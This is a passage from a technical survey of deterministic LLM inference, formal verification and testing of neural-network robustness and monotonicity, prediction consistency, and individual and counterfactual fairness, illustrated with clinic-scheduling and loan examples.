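The kernel proof covers Triton source code. It assumes that the compiler and the GPU preserve the order of operations, and that the tool translates the code correctly. The engine proof takes the kernel results as given, and no program checks that the two parts state them in the same way. The attention proof also assumes that no value is infinite or undefined, which Vosti doesn't check at runtime. All 5,488 test comparisons on seven models matched, which supports these assumptions for the tested configurations but doesn't prove them.

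Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so the proof doesn't extend to systems that spread a model over many GPUs. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and 65,000 lines of proof, which a computer checks in under a minute.

Qin and colleagues found that Vosti generated tokens at 1.36 to 3.19 times the speed of vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but processed prompts more slowly than both vLLM and SGLang. In a simulated agent workload, Vosti finished sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both programs' ordinary modes. The workload suits Vosti because generation took more than 90 per cent of its session time.

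### Different kernels and different GPUs

Two kernels can each be deterministic and still produce different results from the same input. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) compares two kernels for models whose weights and activations are 8-bit integers. The two kernels generated different text on all eight prompts tested. The difference comes from the last step, where the kernel multiplies the integer total by two scale factors and rounds the result. The sums can't cause it, because integer addition is exact in any order.

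Chen removed the disagreement between the kernels by requiring every scale factor to be a power of two. Multiplying a binary number by a power of two only moves its binary point, as multiplying a decimal number by 10 moves its decimal point, so it adds no rounding error. The kernels then produced identical text on all eight prompts for each of three model sizes. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, changed by between −0.28 and +0.48 per cent.

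A simpler approach would be to accept small differences between kernels. Chen tested this by adding five kinds of fault to the last step, and four never triggered a check. With ordinary scale factors, these faults changed a result by at most one increment in the number format, which is also the smallest difference a tolerance has to allow.

Image models show how visible such differences can become. Conde and colleagues generated images with six models, keeping the prompt and seed fixed. Exact replays always matched bit for bit, but most models gave a different image when the request ran in a batch:

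- HiDream-O1 gave identical images in 16-bit floating-point and 8-bit integer formats, but not in an 8-bit floating-point format.
- Janus-Pro changed all 100 test images. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the average was about 0.4. This model builds an image token by token, so one changed token can affect the rest, as in text.
- Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard correctly when it ran alone and with wrong digits in a batch, although most altered images were as good as the originals.

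Moving Janus-Pro to another type of GPU also changed every image, by about as much as batching did.

### What determinism buys

With deterministic inference, an operator investigating a wrong booking can replay the model's run from the logged prompt and seed, without recreating the load on the server. An auditor can recompute a reply and check that it matches exactly, which can reveal faults that a tolerance would hide. Both need the original configuration, so a compiler update or a new GPU can make an old log impossible to replay.

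Auditing where a model came from also requires reproducible training. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that even when a developer publishes the weights, code and data, outsiders can't verify that the weights came from that data unless they retrain the model and get bit-for-bit identical weights. Random seeds, data order, software versions and hardware all affect the result. Hatta cites a method that exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models, but retraining a large language model is usually too expensive.

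Deterministic inference can help with training too. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own outputs, and the software that generates them often rounds differently from the software that updates the weights. In one run by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the reward collapse partway through. Making the results of the two match bit for bit prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

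For the clinic, the main benefit of determinism is that leak tests are easier to interpret. Without it, a reply that changes when the diagnosis is swapped may have changed only because the server was busier. With deterministic inference and the same seed, the change must come from the diagnosis. The change may still be harmless. The assistant that reverses the meaning of its coin toss for diabetes patients would fail this test, although its replies reveal nothing.

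If the clinic saves money by running its tests in deterministic mode and serving patients in the fast mode, the tests won't cover every reply that patients get, because rounding in the fast mode can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. LLM-42 reduces this problem by keeping the overhead of determinism low when few requests need it, but the problem remains for requests that run without checks.

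Determinism also doesn't guarantee quality. Qin et al. note that a server that always returns zeros would satisfy their definition. Nor do repeated answers indicate confidence. If the sampler always takes the highest score, a model that is almost undecided between two appointment lengths will give the same one every time. The definition also covers only identical prompts. If one colleague asks "Anything on Tuesday?" and another asks "Is Tuesday free?", a deterministic assistant may offer the first a slot and turn the second away every time.

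## Robustness, monotonicity and consistency as comparisons between inputs

Deterministic inference guarantees only that identical requests get identical answers, but people usually expect more of a model. A rounding error in a test result shouldn't change a patient's treatment, a worse result shouldn't lower the patient's priority, and a reworded question should get the same answer. Each requirement compares runs on inputs that differ in some permitted way.

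### Four requirements on a small network

Suppose the clinic uses a neural network to score how urgent a case is. The network takes two test results, $a$ and $b$, on a scale from −1 to 1. It has two ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and a weighted sum, and it adds their outputs:

$$N(a,b)=\max(0,a+b)+\max(0,a-b)$$

Patients who score above 1 get a 40-minute slot, and everyone else gets 20 minutes. Here $x$ is the pair of results, $c(x)$ is the slot length, and $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the larger of the two differences between $x$ and $x'$.

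| Requirement | Definition | This network |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at $x_0$ | $c(x')=c(x_0)$ whenever $\lVert x'-x_0\rVert\le\varepsilon$ | holds at (0.8, 0) for $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
| Global robustness | $c(x)=c(x')$ whenever $\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\varepsilon$ | fails |
| Lipschitz continuity with constant $K$ | $\lvert N(x)-N(x')\rvert\le K\lVert x-x'\rVert$ for all $x,x'$ | holds for $K=2$ |
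| Monotonicity in one input | raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers $N$ | holds for $a$, fails for $b$ |

Local robustness is a trace property once we know the label at $x_0$. The network assigns 40 minutes to (0.8, 0), so a single run that assigns 20 minutes to a nearby input is a violation. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that global robustness has no fixed reference input. If the network assigns 40 minutes to (0.55, 0), we can't tell from that run alone whether anything is wrong. We see the violation only when we compare it with the run on (0.45, 0), which gets 20 minutes. Global robustness, Lipschitz continuity and monotonicity all compare two runs, so they are 2-safety requirements.

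Lipschitz continuity bounds the change in output for every distance between inputs. With $K=2$, results that differ by 0.1 can change the score by at most 0.2, and results that differ by 0.01 can change it by at most 0.02. Every ReLU network satisfies the definition for some $K$, so the size of $K$ matters.

Monotonicity in one input requires the other inputs to be held fixed, a condition that is easy to forget. The formula that Boetius and Leue give constrains only the input that rises. Two patients with the same value of that input then form a permitted pair in either order, so they must get the same output, and the network has to ignore every other input.

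### Why a useful classifier can't be robust everywhere

If the set of inputs is connected, only a constant classifier can be globally robust, whatever the positive value of $\varepsilon$. If a classifier gives one input 20 minutes and another 40, we can move from the first to the second through the set in steps no longer than $\varepsilon$. The slot length must change during at least one step, and the two ends of that step are close inputs with different classes.

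A yes-or-no input, such as whether the patient smokes, can't change in small steps, so it divides the inputs into separate pieces. A globally robust classifier could therefore treat smokers and non-smokers differently, but it would still have to give all smokers the same slot, whatever their test results.

Boetius and Leue describe two ways to weaken the requirement. One is to limit the change in the score instead of the class. The clinic's network meets a score limit of 0.2 for inputs 0.1 apart. The other is to let the network output "not robust here" for inputs near the boundary.

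### Requiring robustness only where the network is confident

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, instead use the network's confidence, which is the largest of the probabilities it assigns to the classes. For a threshold $\kappa$, they require

$$\forall x,x':\ \lVert x-x'\rVert\le\varepsilon\ \land\ \mathrm{conf}(x)>\kappa\ \Rightarrow\ c(x)=c(x').$$

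Either input can play the role of $x$, so the class can change only if the confidence is at most $\kappa$ for both inputs. An attacker who makes a small change therefore can't overturn a confident decision, or turn an uncertain decision into a confident one for a different class.

To see what this leaves uncovered, suppose the clinic's network computes its confidence as $1/(1+e^{-\lvert N-1\rvert})$. Inputs 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.2 in score, so the slot can't change if the score is more than 0.2 away from 1. A score that far from 1 gives a confidence above about 0.55, so the requirement holds at that threshold. If a developer multiplies $N-1$ by 10 before computing the confidence, every patient still gets the same slot, but the lowest threshold at which the requirement holds rises to about 0.88.

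If the clinic had fixed the threshold at 0.75, the original network would pass and the rescaled one would fail, even though they make identical decisions. The original would pass only because its confidence never exceeds 0.73, so the requirement wouldn't apply to any patient. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can be safe for this reason alone, and they treat calibration as a separate problem. A certified threshold means little unless the developer also reports how many real inputs exceed it.

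The requirement also does not measure accuracy, so a network can pass while being confidently wrong about a patient and everyone similar. It does not protect patients who score between 0.8 and 1.2, for whom a small measurement error is most likely to matter.

### Two copies with tied inputs

Tools check these requirements by self-composition, which combines two copies of the network and relates their inputs with constraints such as $\lvert a-a'\rvert\le 0.1$. A solver then searches for inputs that violate the requirement. Boetius and Leue show how to do this with verifiers built for single networks. They put a small fixed network in front of the copies to generate every permitted pair of inputs, and another behind them whose output is negative exactly when the pair violates the requirement.

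A solver may have to consider each ReLU unit as active or inactive in both copies, and every additional unit multiplies the number of combinations, so many tools compute bounds instead. Suppose the clinic wants a proof that results 0.1 apart never change the score by more than 0.25. If $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ are the differences between the copies' inputs, then the differences that reach the two units are $\Delta u=\Delta a+\Delta b$ and $\Delta v=\Delta a-\Delta b$.

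1. Bounding each copy separately gives almost nothing. Each unit outputs between 0 and 2, so the score lies between 0 and 4, and two scores could differ by 4.
2. Bounding the differences is much better. Both $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ lie between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU unit never enlarges a difference, so the scores differ by at most 0.4.
3. A linear bound also keeps track of how $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are related. The first unit's output rises by at most $(\Delta u+0.2)/2$ and the second's by at most $(\Delta v+0.2)/2$. The sum is $\Delta a+0.2$, which is at most 0.3.
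4. This is still above 0.25, so the tool splits the problem by the sign of $\Delta u$. If $\Delta u\le 0$, the first unit's output can't rise and the second's rises by at most 0.2, so this case is finished.
5. If $\Delta u\ge 0$, the bound is still 0.3, and the tool splits again by the sign of $\Delta v$. If $\Delta v\ge 0$, the two outputs rise by at most $\Delta u+\Delta v=2\Delta a\le 0.2$. If $\Delta v\le 0$, only the first unit's output can rise, again by at most 0.2.

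Every case is below 0.25, and swapping the copies covers a fall in the score, so the proof is complete. The bound of 0.2 is exact, since moving from (0.5, 0) to (0.6, 0) raises the score from 1.0 to 1.2.

Steps 1 to 3 are bound propagation, and the splitting is called branch and bound. Earlier tools split on whether a unit is active in one copy. SABRE, the tool from *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, splits on the sign of a difference between the copies, as in steps 4 and 5.

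SABRE can't prove every true bound this way. For example, a network that computes $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ returns $x$, so inputs 0.1 apart give outputs 0.1 apart. If we know only that $x$ rose by up to 0.1, the first unit's output might have risen by 0.1 and the second's might have fallen by 0.1, which gives a bound of 0.2. To get a tighter bound, a tool has to split on the sign of $x$ itself.

### From 50 units to several thousand

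According to Boetius and Leue, researchers in 2017 found global robustness infeasible to verify with the tools they had. Athavale and colleagues built their method on Marabou, an existing verifier, and tested four networks with up to 50 units that predict credit risk, income, reoffending and bar exam results. Each robustness query took about a minute or less. Three networks were robust at every confidence above 0.5. The credit network had counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7, and a 45-second search put its lowest safe threshold at 0.75.

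The network in these proofs was right 71 per cent of the time on the German Credit data. A network that always answered "good" would be right 70 per cent of the time, because 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, and it would be perfectly robust.

The method also has to approximate the function that turns scores into probabilities. The approximation is almost exact for two classes, but the confidence can be off by 0.17 with three classes and by 0.33 with five, so the tool may report false counterexamples. Athavale and colleagues limit the method to networks with two to five outputs.

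Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, avoid this approximation by changing the network. The network's units are logic gates such as NAND and XOR, each with two one-bit inputs, and training chooses the type of each gate. Each class has its own group of output gates, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most ones. Its confidence is that class's share of all the ones. Two copies of such a network translate exactly into a Boolean formula, which a standard solver can check.

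Their networks have three layers of 50 to 300 gates. With an eight-hour limit per search, the solver found the lowest safe threshold for most of them, including networks with five classes, but it often timed out on the larger credit networks. Adding output gates slowed the solver far more than adding gates elsewhere, probably because more output gates allow more distinct confidence values.

Kresse and colleagues also checked whether any input reaches the certified threshold. For the income task with two classes, none did when numerical inputs could differ by four or five steps, so those proofs applied to no inputs. They note that Athavale and colleagues didn't make this check. They also couldn't reproduce the earlier run times, even after contacting that team, and some of their attempts took minutes.

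SABRE handles larger networks, but limits the change in one output instead of using confidence. The experiments cover 817 problems. A tool called RaVeN first tries to solve each one with bounds alone, and SABRE splits those that remain:

| Task | Units | Problems | Solved by bounds alone | Also solved by splitting | Average time with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 86 s |
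| Digits, fully connected network | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 138 s |
| Digits, convolutional network | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 396 s |
| Small photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 47% of the limit |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 39% of the limit |

The time limit for the last two tasks was 30 minutes to two hours, depending on how far apart the inputs could be. Altogether, the two steps solved 319 problems, or 39 per cent. SABRE solved 204 problems that bounds alone could not, while splitting on individual units solved at most 98. The photographs were an exception, with splitting on individual units solving 16 problems and SABRE five when pixels could differ by only one brightness level out of 256.

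In the image experiments, "global" refers only to pairs of images that both lie within 2 to 12 brightness levels of one chosen image at every pixel. A proof covers all pairs in this small region, which is more than local robustness requires but far less than all possible images.

### Enforcing the requirement during training

A developer whose network fails verification still has to repair it. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) makes verification part of training. A network of any size computes intermediate numbers, and two much simpler models compute a lower and an upper limit for each. The system clips the numbers to these limits and passes them to a final linear layer. A solver then doesn't need to analyze the network, because the limits hold whatever the network computes.

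During training, the solver looks for pairs of inputs that could violate the requirement, and the training procedure penalises them. After training, the procedure adjusts the simple models and the final layer until the solver proves that no pair violates the requirement. The architecture makes this proof computationally feasible but doesn't guarantee that the process will succeed, although it did for every model that Francobaldi and colleagues report.

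They tested robustness on recognising handwritten zeros. The requirement limits how much the score can differ between any two images whose pixels differ by at most a given amount. If an image's score is further from the decision boundary than this limit, no permitted change can flip the decision, and the system can certify it immediately. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, the percentages of 1,000 test images were:

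| Training method | Correct | Correct under attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6 | 66.8 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| SMiLE | 95.9 | 92.2 | 90.6 |

SMiLE's accuracy loss is larger than it looks because only about one digit in ten is a zero. A network that always answered "not zero" would be right about 90 per cent of the time, and no attack could change its answer. SMiLE did better for pixel changes of up to 0.01, with 98.8 per cent correct and 97.6 per cent certified.

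CROWN-IBP was more accurate than SMiLE, but it trains for robustness only around the training images and has to check every new image separately. Prediction and checking on the test images took 11.2 seconds with CROWN-IBP and 0.03 seconds with SMiLE. These results favour CROWN-IBP unless a developer needs a guarantee for all inputs or very fast certificates, either of which could justify SMiLE's lower accuracy.

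### Testing when proof is out of reach

Testing needs only the ability to run a model, so it also works for models too large to verify. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2023) introduced NOMOS, which it describes as the first language for writing general $k$-safety requirements for such models. A NOMOS specification states how the inputs must be related, gives the code that runs the model, and states how the outputs must be related. A tool then generates test inputs and reports violations.

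Metamorphic testing checks whether a model's outputs on related inputs compare as they should. For a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, one such test adds between one and ten felonies to a record and runs the model on both versions. The predicted risk must not fall when the felonies are added. The main attraction of this approach is that testers don't need to know the correct risk for either record. Like monitoring, these tests can show that a model violates a requirement but can't prove that it always meets it.

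Some NOMOS requirements compare many runs. One is a 20-safety requirement for a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The program plays ten games on one surface and ten on a lowered version with the same random seeds. It must land successfully at least as many times on the lowered surface, where it has more time.

The tester has to choose relations that hold. Another specification adds the complaints from one hotel review to a second review and requires that the model not judge the result more positive than the second review alone. But if the complaints section reads "None, everything was perfect", a more positive judgment would be reasonable, and the reported violation would be a fault in the test.

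### When two prompts ask the same question

Prediction consistency applies the same idea to language models. Write $p\sim p'$ if two prompts ask the same question. For a deterministic model, the requirement is

$$\forall p,p':\ p\sim p'\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{answer}(p)=\mathrm{answer}(p').$$

For a model that samples its answers, a tester would compare the probabilities of each answer instead. Fairness requirements have a similar form, but apply to pairs of people rather than pairs of prompts.

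For multiple-choice questions, a program can create the pairs by reordering the options. It must compare the text of the chosen options, not their letters. A model that always chooses A gives the same letter in all 24 orders of four options, but it chooses any given text in only six of them. The program also has to leave out questions with options such as "both A and B", whose meaning depends on the order.

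The person who reworded a question, a panel of readers or another language model has to judge whether the new version means the same as the original, and any of them can be wrong. "Anything on Tuesday?" and "Is Tuesday free?" look equivalent, but the second could mean that the person asking wants the whole day. If Tuesday has one slot left, "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second are both correct. If 50 of 1,000 supposed paraphrases differ in this way, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 95 per cent for consistency.

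Consistency has to be measured separately from accuracy, because a model can give the same answer to every wording of a question and always be wrong. A model can also be right on 80 per cent of questions in each of two wordings but give the same answer in both to only 60 per cent, if it gets different questions wrong each time.

Testers must judge whether an edit changes a question's meaning, even when the edit is small. Suppose a patient asks whether to come in today with a slight fever. Someone could change "slight fever" to "mild fever", then to "fever", "high fever" and finally "very high fever". Each question is close to the one before, but the right answer changes somewhere along the way. A model required to keep its answer the same after every small edit would either turn away the patient with a very high fever or call in the one with a slight fever.

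## Individual and counterfactual fairness

Fairness requirements make the same kind of comparison between decisions about people. Individual fairness might require a bank to treat similar loan applicants alike, so someone has to define "similar". Counterfactual fairness might require the bank to decide about a woman as it would have decided if she were a man, which depends on a theory of what else about her would have been different.

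### Similar applicants and swapped attributes

Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined it for systems that may use chance. Let $M(x)$ be the distribution over outcomes for person $x$, let $d(x,y)$ measure how different two people are for the task at hand, and let $D$ measure the distance between two distributions. The requirement is

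$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)\quad\text{for all people } x,y.$$

This is a Lipschitz condition over pairs of people. For yes-or-no loan decisions, $D$ can be the difference between two approval probabilities. Suppose $d$ is the difference in income, in thousands, divided by 100. A bank that approves an applicant earning 44 with probability 0.44 and one earning 46 with probability 0.46 treats this pair fairly. A bank that approves exactly those who earn at least 45 does not, because the applicants' approval probabilities differ by 1 while their distance is only 0.02. Randomizing decisions lets the treatment change gradually with income.

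If each trace records the applicant and the approval probability $p$, individual fairness is a 2-safety requirement:

$$\forall t,t'\in T:\ |p(t)-p(t')|\le d(\mathrm{applicant}(t),\mathrm{applicant}(t')).$$

If the traces record only the final answer, a checker has to compare distributions, as for differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues show that differential privacy with $\delta=0$ is a special case of their fairness condition. In this case, datasets take the place of people, $D$ is the logarithm of the largest ratio between output probabilities, and $d$ is $\varepsilon$ times the number of records that differ.

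Dependency fairness requires that changing only the protected attribute, such as sex or race, changes nothing. For a deterministic system it is

$$\forall t,t'\in T:\ \mathrm{other\ features}(t)=\mathrm{other\ features}(t')\Rightarrow \mathrm{decision}(t)=\mathrm{decision}(t').$$

This is noninterference with the protected attribute as the secret, so it is also a 2-safety property. It follows from individual fairness if $d$ is zero for people who differ only in that attribute. A bank can satisfy it by deleting the attribute from its data. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) considers this approach, known as fairness through unawareness, too permissive, because features such as zip codes can correlate closely with ethnicity.

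### A loan rule that passes the swap and fails the counterfactual test

Counterfactual fairness also accounts for the protected attribute's effects on other features. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines it with a structural causal model, which has unobserved background variables and an equation that computes each observed variable from its causes.

Suppose employers pay women 10 less than equally qualified men, again in thousands. Let $u$ stand for everything else that determines pay, and let $w$ be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man:

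$$\mathrm{income}=u-10w$$

The bank approves applicants who earn at least 45. A woman who earns 42 applies, and the bank refuses her. If we change "woman" to "man" on the form and leave the income at 42, the bank still refuses, so the rule passes the test for dependency fairness. The counterfactual test has three steps:

1. Infer the background variables from what we know about her. Since $42=u-10$, her $u$ is 52.
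2. Set $w$ to 0 and keep $u$ at 52.
3. Recompute everything that depends on $w$. Her income becomes 52, and the bank approves.

The decision changes, so the rule is not counterfactually fair. To compare whole groups, suppose that $u$ is spread evenly between 20 and 70 for both men and women:

| Rule | Dependency fairness | Counterfactual fairness | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
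| Approve from 45 | holds | fails | 50% | 30% |
| Approve men from 45, women from 35 | fails | holds | 50% | 50% |
| Refuse everyone | holds | holds | 0% | 0% |

The rule with two thresholds approves exactly the applicants whose $u$ is at least 45. Checking this requires the applicant's sex, so the rule fails dependency fairness. Dependency fairness requires the bank to decide on income alone, and counterfactual fairness then requires the same decision at incomes 10 apart. If approval also never becomes less likely as income rises, every applicant must get the same decision, so no useful rule of this kind can pass both tests.

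Kusner and colleagues describe a similar conflict in car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no worse than others. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges this group. A linear model that uses both race and colour can separate the two reasons for choosing red and is counterfactually fair.

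"Counterfactual Fairness" proves that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect. Its training method therefore estimates the background variables and then learns to predict from them. This can reduce accuracy. If prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of one group, and unemployed people default on loans more often, even a perfect predictor of default is not counterfactually fair.

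### The two runs share variables that the bank never sees

Kusner and colleagues' general definition compares probabilities, because the evidence may not determine the background variables. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ the other features, and $\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)$ the prediction after setting $A$ to $a'$ and recomputing its effects. For every $x$, $a$, $a'$ and $y$, they require

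$$\Pr[\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a]=\Pr[\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a].$$

Both sides condition on the real applicant. If the predictor is a deterministic function of $a$ and $x$, the left side is always 0 or 1. The prediction must therefore stay the same for every background value that fits the applicant, except on a set of probability zero.

For such predictors, counterfactual fairness is a hyperproperty of a larger system, which consists of the causal model and the predictor together. Let each trace record the background variables, the attribute, the features and the decision, and let $T$ include every combination of background and attribute. The requirement becomes

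$$\forall t,t'\in T:\ u(t)=u(t')\Rightarrow\mathrm{decision}(t)=\mathrm{decision}(t').$$

Counterfactual fairness is observational determinism, and therefore a 2-safety property. The background variables serve as the public inputs, although they are unobserved. Kusner and colleagues draw the comparison as a "twin network" that copies everything the protected attribute affects and shares the background variables between the copies. This construction is self-composition applied to a causal model.

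It is not a hyperproperty of the predictor's own traces unless someone first supplies the causal model. The network's weights don't contain that model, and data may not settle it either. Suppose women earn 30 or 50 and men earn 40 or 60, each with probability one half. Two causal models fit these facts:

| Background | Income as a woman | Income as a man, model 1 | Income as a man, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
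| $u=0$ | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| $u=1$ | 50 | 60 | 40 |

Under model 1, the threshold of 45 is counterfactually fair, because each person would be on the same side of it whether they were a woman or a man. Under model 2, changing anyone's sex reverses the decision. Even if an experiment could assign sex at random, it would produce the same incomes under both models. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the equations is a strong assumption.

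### Replacing the causal model with a swap

Some formal work uses "counterfactual" for simply swapping the value of a protected attribute. Wurm cites Kusner and colleagues for counterfactual fairness but defines it as the requirement that transforming a protected coordinate of the input leave the classification unchanged. Francobaldi and colleagues call two inputs "mutually counterfactual" if they agree on everything except race.

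A swap is much easier to specify, and a verifier can check it with two copies of the network whose inputs are equal except for the swapped attribute. But it tests dependency fairness rather than counterfactual fairness. In the loan example, it accepts the rule that refuses a woman because employers underpaid her and rejects the rule that corrects for the underpayment.

When the causal effect is simple, a verifier could include it in the transformation. For the loan example, the map

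$$(w,\ \mathrm{income})\mapsto(1-w,\ \mathrm{income}+20w-10)$$

adds 10 to a woman's income when it changes her sex and subtracts 10 from a man's. The map is linear apart from constants, so the two copies of the network need only linear constraints, as they do for a plain swap. The verifier still has to get the 10 from somebody's causal model.

### Certified training

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to make a network fair before training starts and keep it fair throughout. They call their requirement individual fairness, but it is dependency fairness in the terms used here. They report that when the verifier Fairify was run on 25 ordinary trained networks, it found violations in 19 and timed out on the other six.

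The method begins with weights close to zero, so the network gives almost the same output for every input and Fairify can prove that the protected attribute never changes a decision. During training, the method applies randomized response to the attribute, sometimes replacing an applicant's true value with another. It sets the replacement rate so that, on average, the updates do not push the network toward using the attribute.

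Zhang and Sun tested six datasets. The table compares ordinary training with theirs, for one protected attribute per dataset:

| Dataset and attribute | Time to verify the initial network | Decisions that survive a swap, ordinary training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 38.1 min | 96.4% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Bank marketing, age | 4.2 min | 84.2% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
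| German Credit, gender | 2.3 min | 87.0% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| COMPAS reoffending, race | 12.0 min | 90.1% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| Patient mortality, gender | 14.9 min | 64.1% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Bar exam, gender | 14.5 min | 25.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

With this method, the swap changed no decisions on the test data. Training on the census data took about 122 seconds, 2 per cent longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR, an earlier certified method, took 497 seconds.

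The guarantee is weaker for the trained network than for the initial one. Fairify proves that the initial network is fair on all inputs. Under the theorem about training, the network is only "expected" to remain fair after an update, and the proof approximates each update by a straight line. Zhang and Sun's bound on the probability of a large deviation shrinks as the number of training samples grows, but a small deviation could still change a decision near the boundary. The perfect test results don't rule out such a change, because they cover only the test applicants.

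A simpler way to get exact dependency fairness is to delete the attribute before training, which requires no proof. If swapping the attribute never changes a network's output, the network already computes a function of the other features alone. Zhang and Sun don't include this option in their comparison. Certified training is more useful when the requirement also lets other features vary, as in Dwork and colleagues' definition, or permits limited use of the attribute.

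Francobaldi and colleagues' SMiLE system lets race affect a network's output, but only up to a chosen limit. They trained five networks on each of three datasets (COMPAS, law school admissions and crime rates) and proved that changing race never moves the output of any of the 15 by more than its limit. For COMPAS, the limits ranged from 0.2 to 1 on the score that is converted into a predicted probability. A change of 1 can raise a probability from 50 to 73 per cent. The loosest limit for law school admissions was 5, which allows a jump from 8 to 92 per cent, so a proof with that limit guarantees very little.

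### Monitoring decisions as they happen

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, check only the decisions that a deployed system actually makes. For a sequence of applicants $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with decisions $z_1,\dots,z_n$, they require

$$\forall i,j:\ d_X(x_i,x_j)\le\varepsilon\Rightarrow d_Z(z_i,z_j)\le\delta.$$

The tool Clemont stores every past decision. When a new one arrives, it searches for earlier applicants who were similar but got a different result, and shows these cases to a human reviewer. Like a monitor for observational determinism, Clemont can show that the system as a whole violates individual fairness, but it can never confirm that the system satisfies it.

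The computational problem is to find close neighbours quickly in a growing history. Clemont can compare the new applicant with everyone in the history, or it can use an index to skip most of them. Rebuilding the index after each decision would take too long, so Clemont rebuilds it periodically and searches applicants added since the last rebuild one by one.

Gupta and colleagues tested the fairness monitors on a laptop. Checking a decision with an index called a $k$-d tree took on average 0.30 milliseconds on German Credit (1,000 people), 0.49 on COMPAS (6,200) and 1.21 on the census data (48,800). Comparing everyone without the index was faster at these sizes. The share of decisions that raised an alarm ranged from zero to more than half, depending on the model and dataset. Models trained for fairness generally raised fewer alarms, but some still raised them.

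Clemont has to keep each applicant's data, whereas a monitor that compares approval rates between groups needs only a few running totals. Clemont also raises the alarm only after the second decision, when the bank may already have refused someone unfairly.

A monitor could check counterfactual fairness in the loan example by adding 10 to each woman's income before looking for neighbours. It would then compare the woman who earns 42 with men who earn about 52. If the causal model behind this adjustment is wrong, the monitor's alarms will be wrong too.

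### Who chooses the similarity measure?

Critics of individual fairness argue that the definition leaves the hardest question open. One of their two premises is that what counts as fair under the definition depends entirely on the distance $d$. This is true. If every pair of applicants is at distance 1, the bank may do anything, and if every pair is at distance 0, it must treat everyone the same. In the loan example, measuring distance by income puts a woman who earns 42 far from a man who earns 52, while measuring it by $u$ makes them identical.

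The other premise is that no neutral procedure yields the right distance measure. Dwork and colleagues largely accept this too, and call justifying access to such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could propose a measure, which the public could then debate and revise. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that what counts as similar in one context may not in another, so one measure won't suit every decision.

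Seemingly minor technical choices also matter. An example in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) divides the difference in two applicants' job experience by the largest difference in the dataset. If the largest difference is ten years, applicants with two and six years of experience are 0.4 apart. If adding one applicant with a much longer career raises the largest difference to 40 years, the same two applicants are only 0.1 apart.

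*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs, which keeps the task manageable, since 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs. A sample can't guarantee the condition for every pair, so the paper aims for a weaker guarantee. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a human arbiter as an alternative. Both proposals make the judgement easier to collect, but somebody still has to make it. The objection therefore doesn't refute individual fairness, but a claim that a system satisfies it means little unless the measure is public.

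### Does it make sense to change someone's race or sex?

One premise of the objection to counterfactual fairness is that a counterfactual needs a definite alternative world. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that we must first choose which worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to ours. Another premise is that race and sex affect so much of a person's life that many different worlds qualify. If a female loan applicant had been born male, she might have gone to another school, chosen another occupation and never needed the loan.

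The best reply is to ask a narrower question. The loan model describes what employers would have paid a man with her qualifications, so it concerns how other people treat her rather than what her life as a man would have been. Kusner and colleagues also mention path-specific versions of the definition, which allow a decision to depend on some effects of the attribute but not others. An analyst could then treat the pay gap as unfair but allow the bank to consider the applicant's choice of occupation.

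Under this reply, the question still has a meaning but no unique answer. Two auditors who disagree about which effects are unfair can reach opposite verdicts on the same network, even if both do the mathematics correctly. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) raises a separate limitation, that fair predictions address an injustice in the world only indirectly. In the example, the corrected rule gives the woman her loan, but she still earns 10 less than she should.

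### Equal treatment of pairs and equal rates for groups

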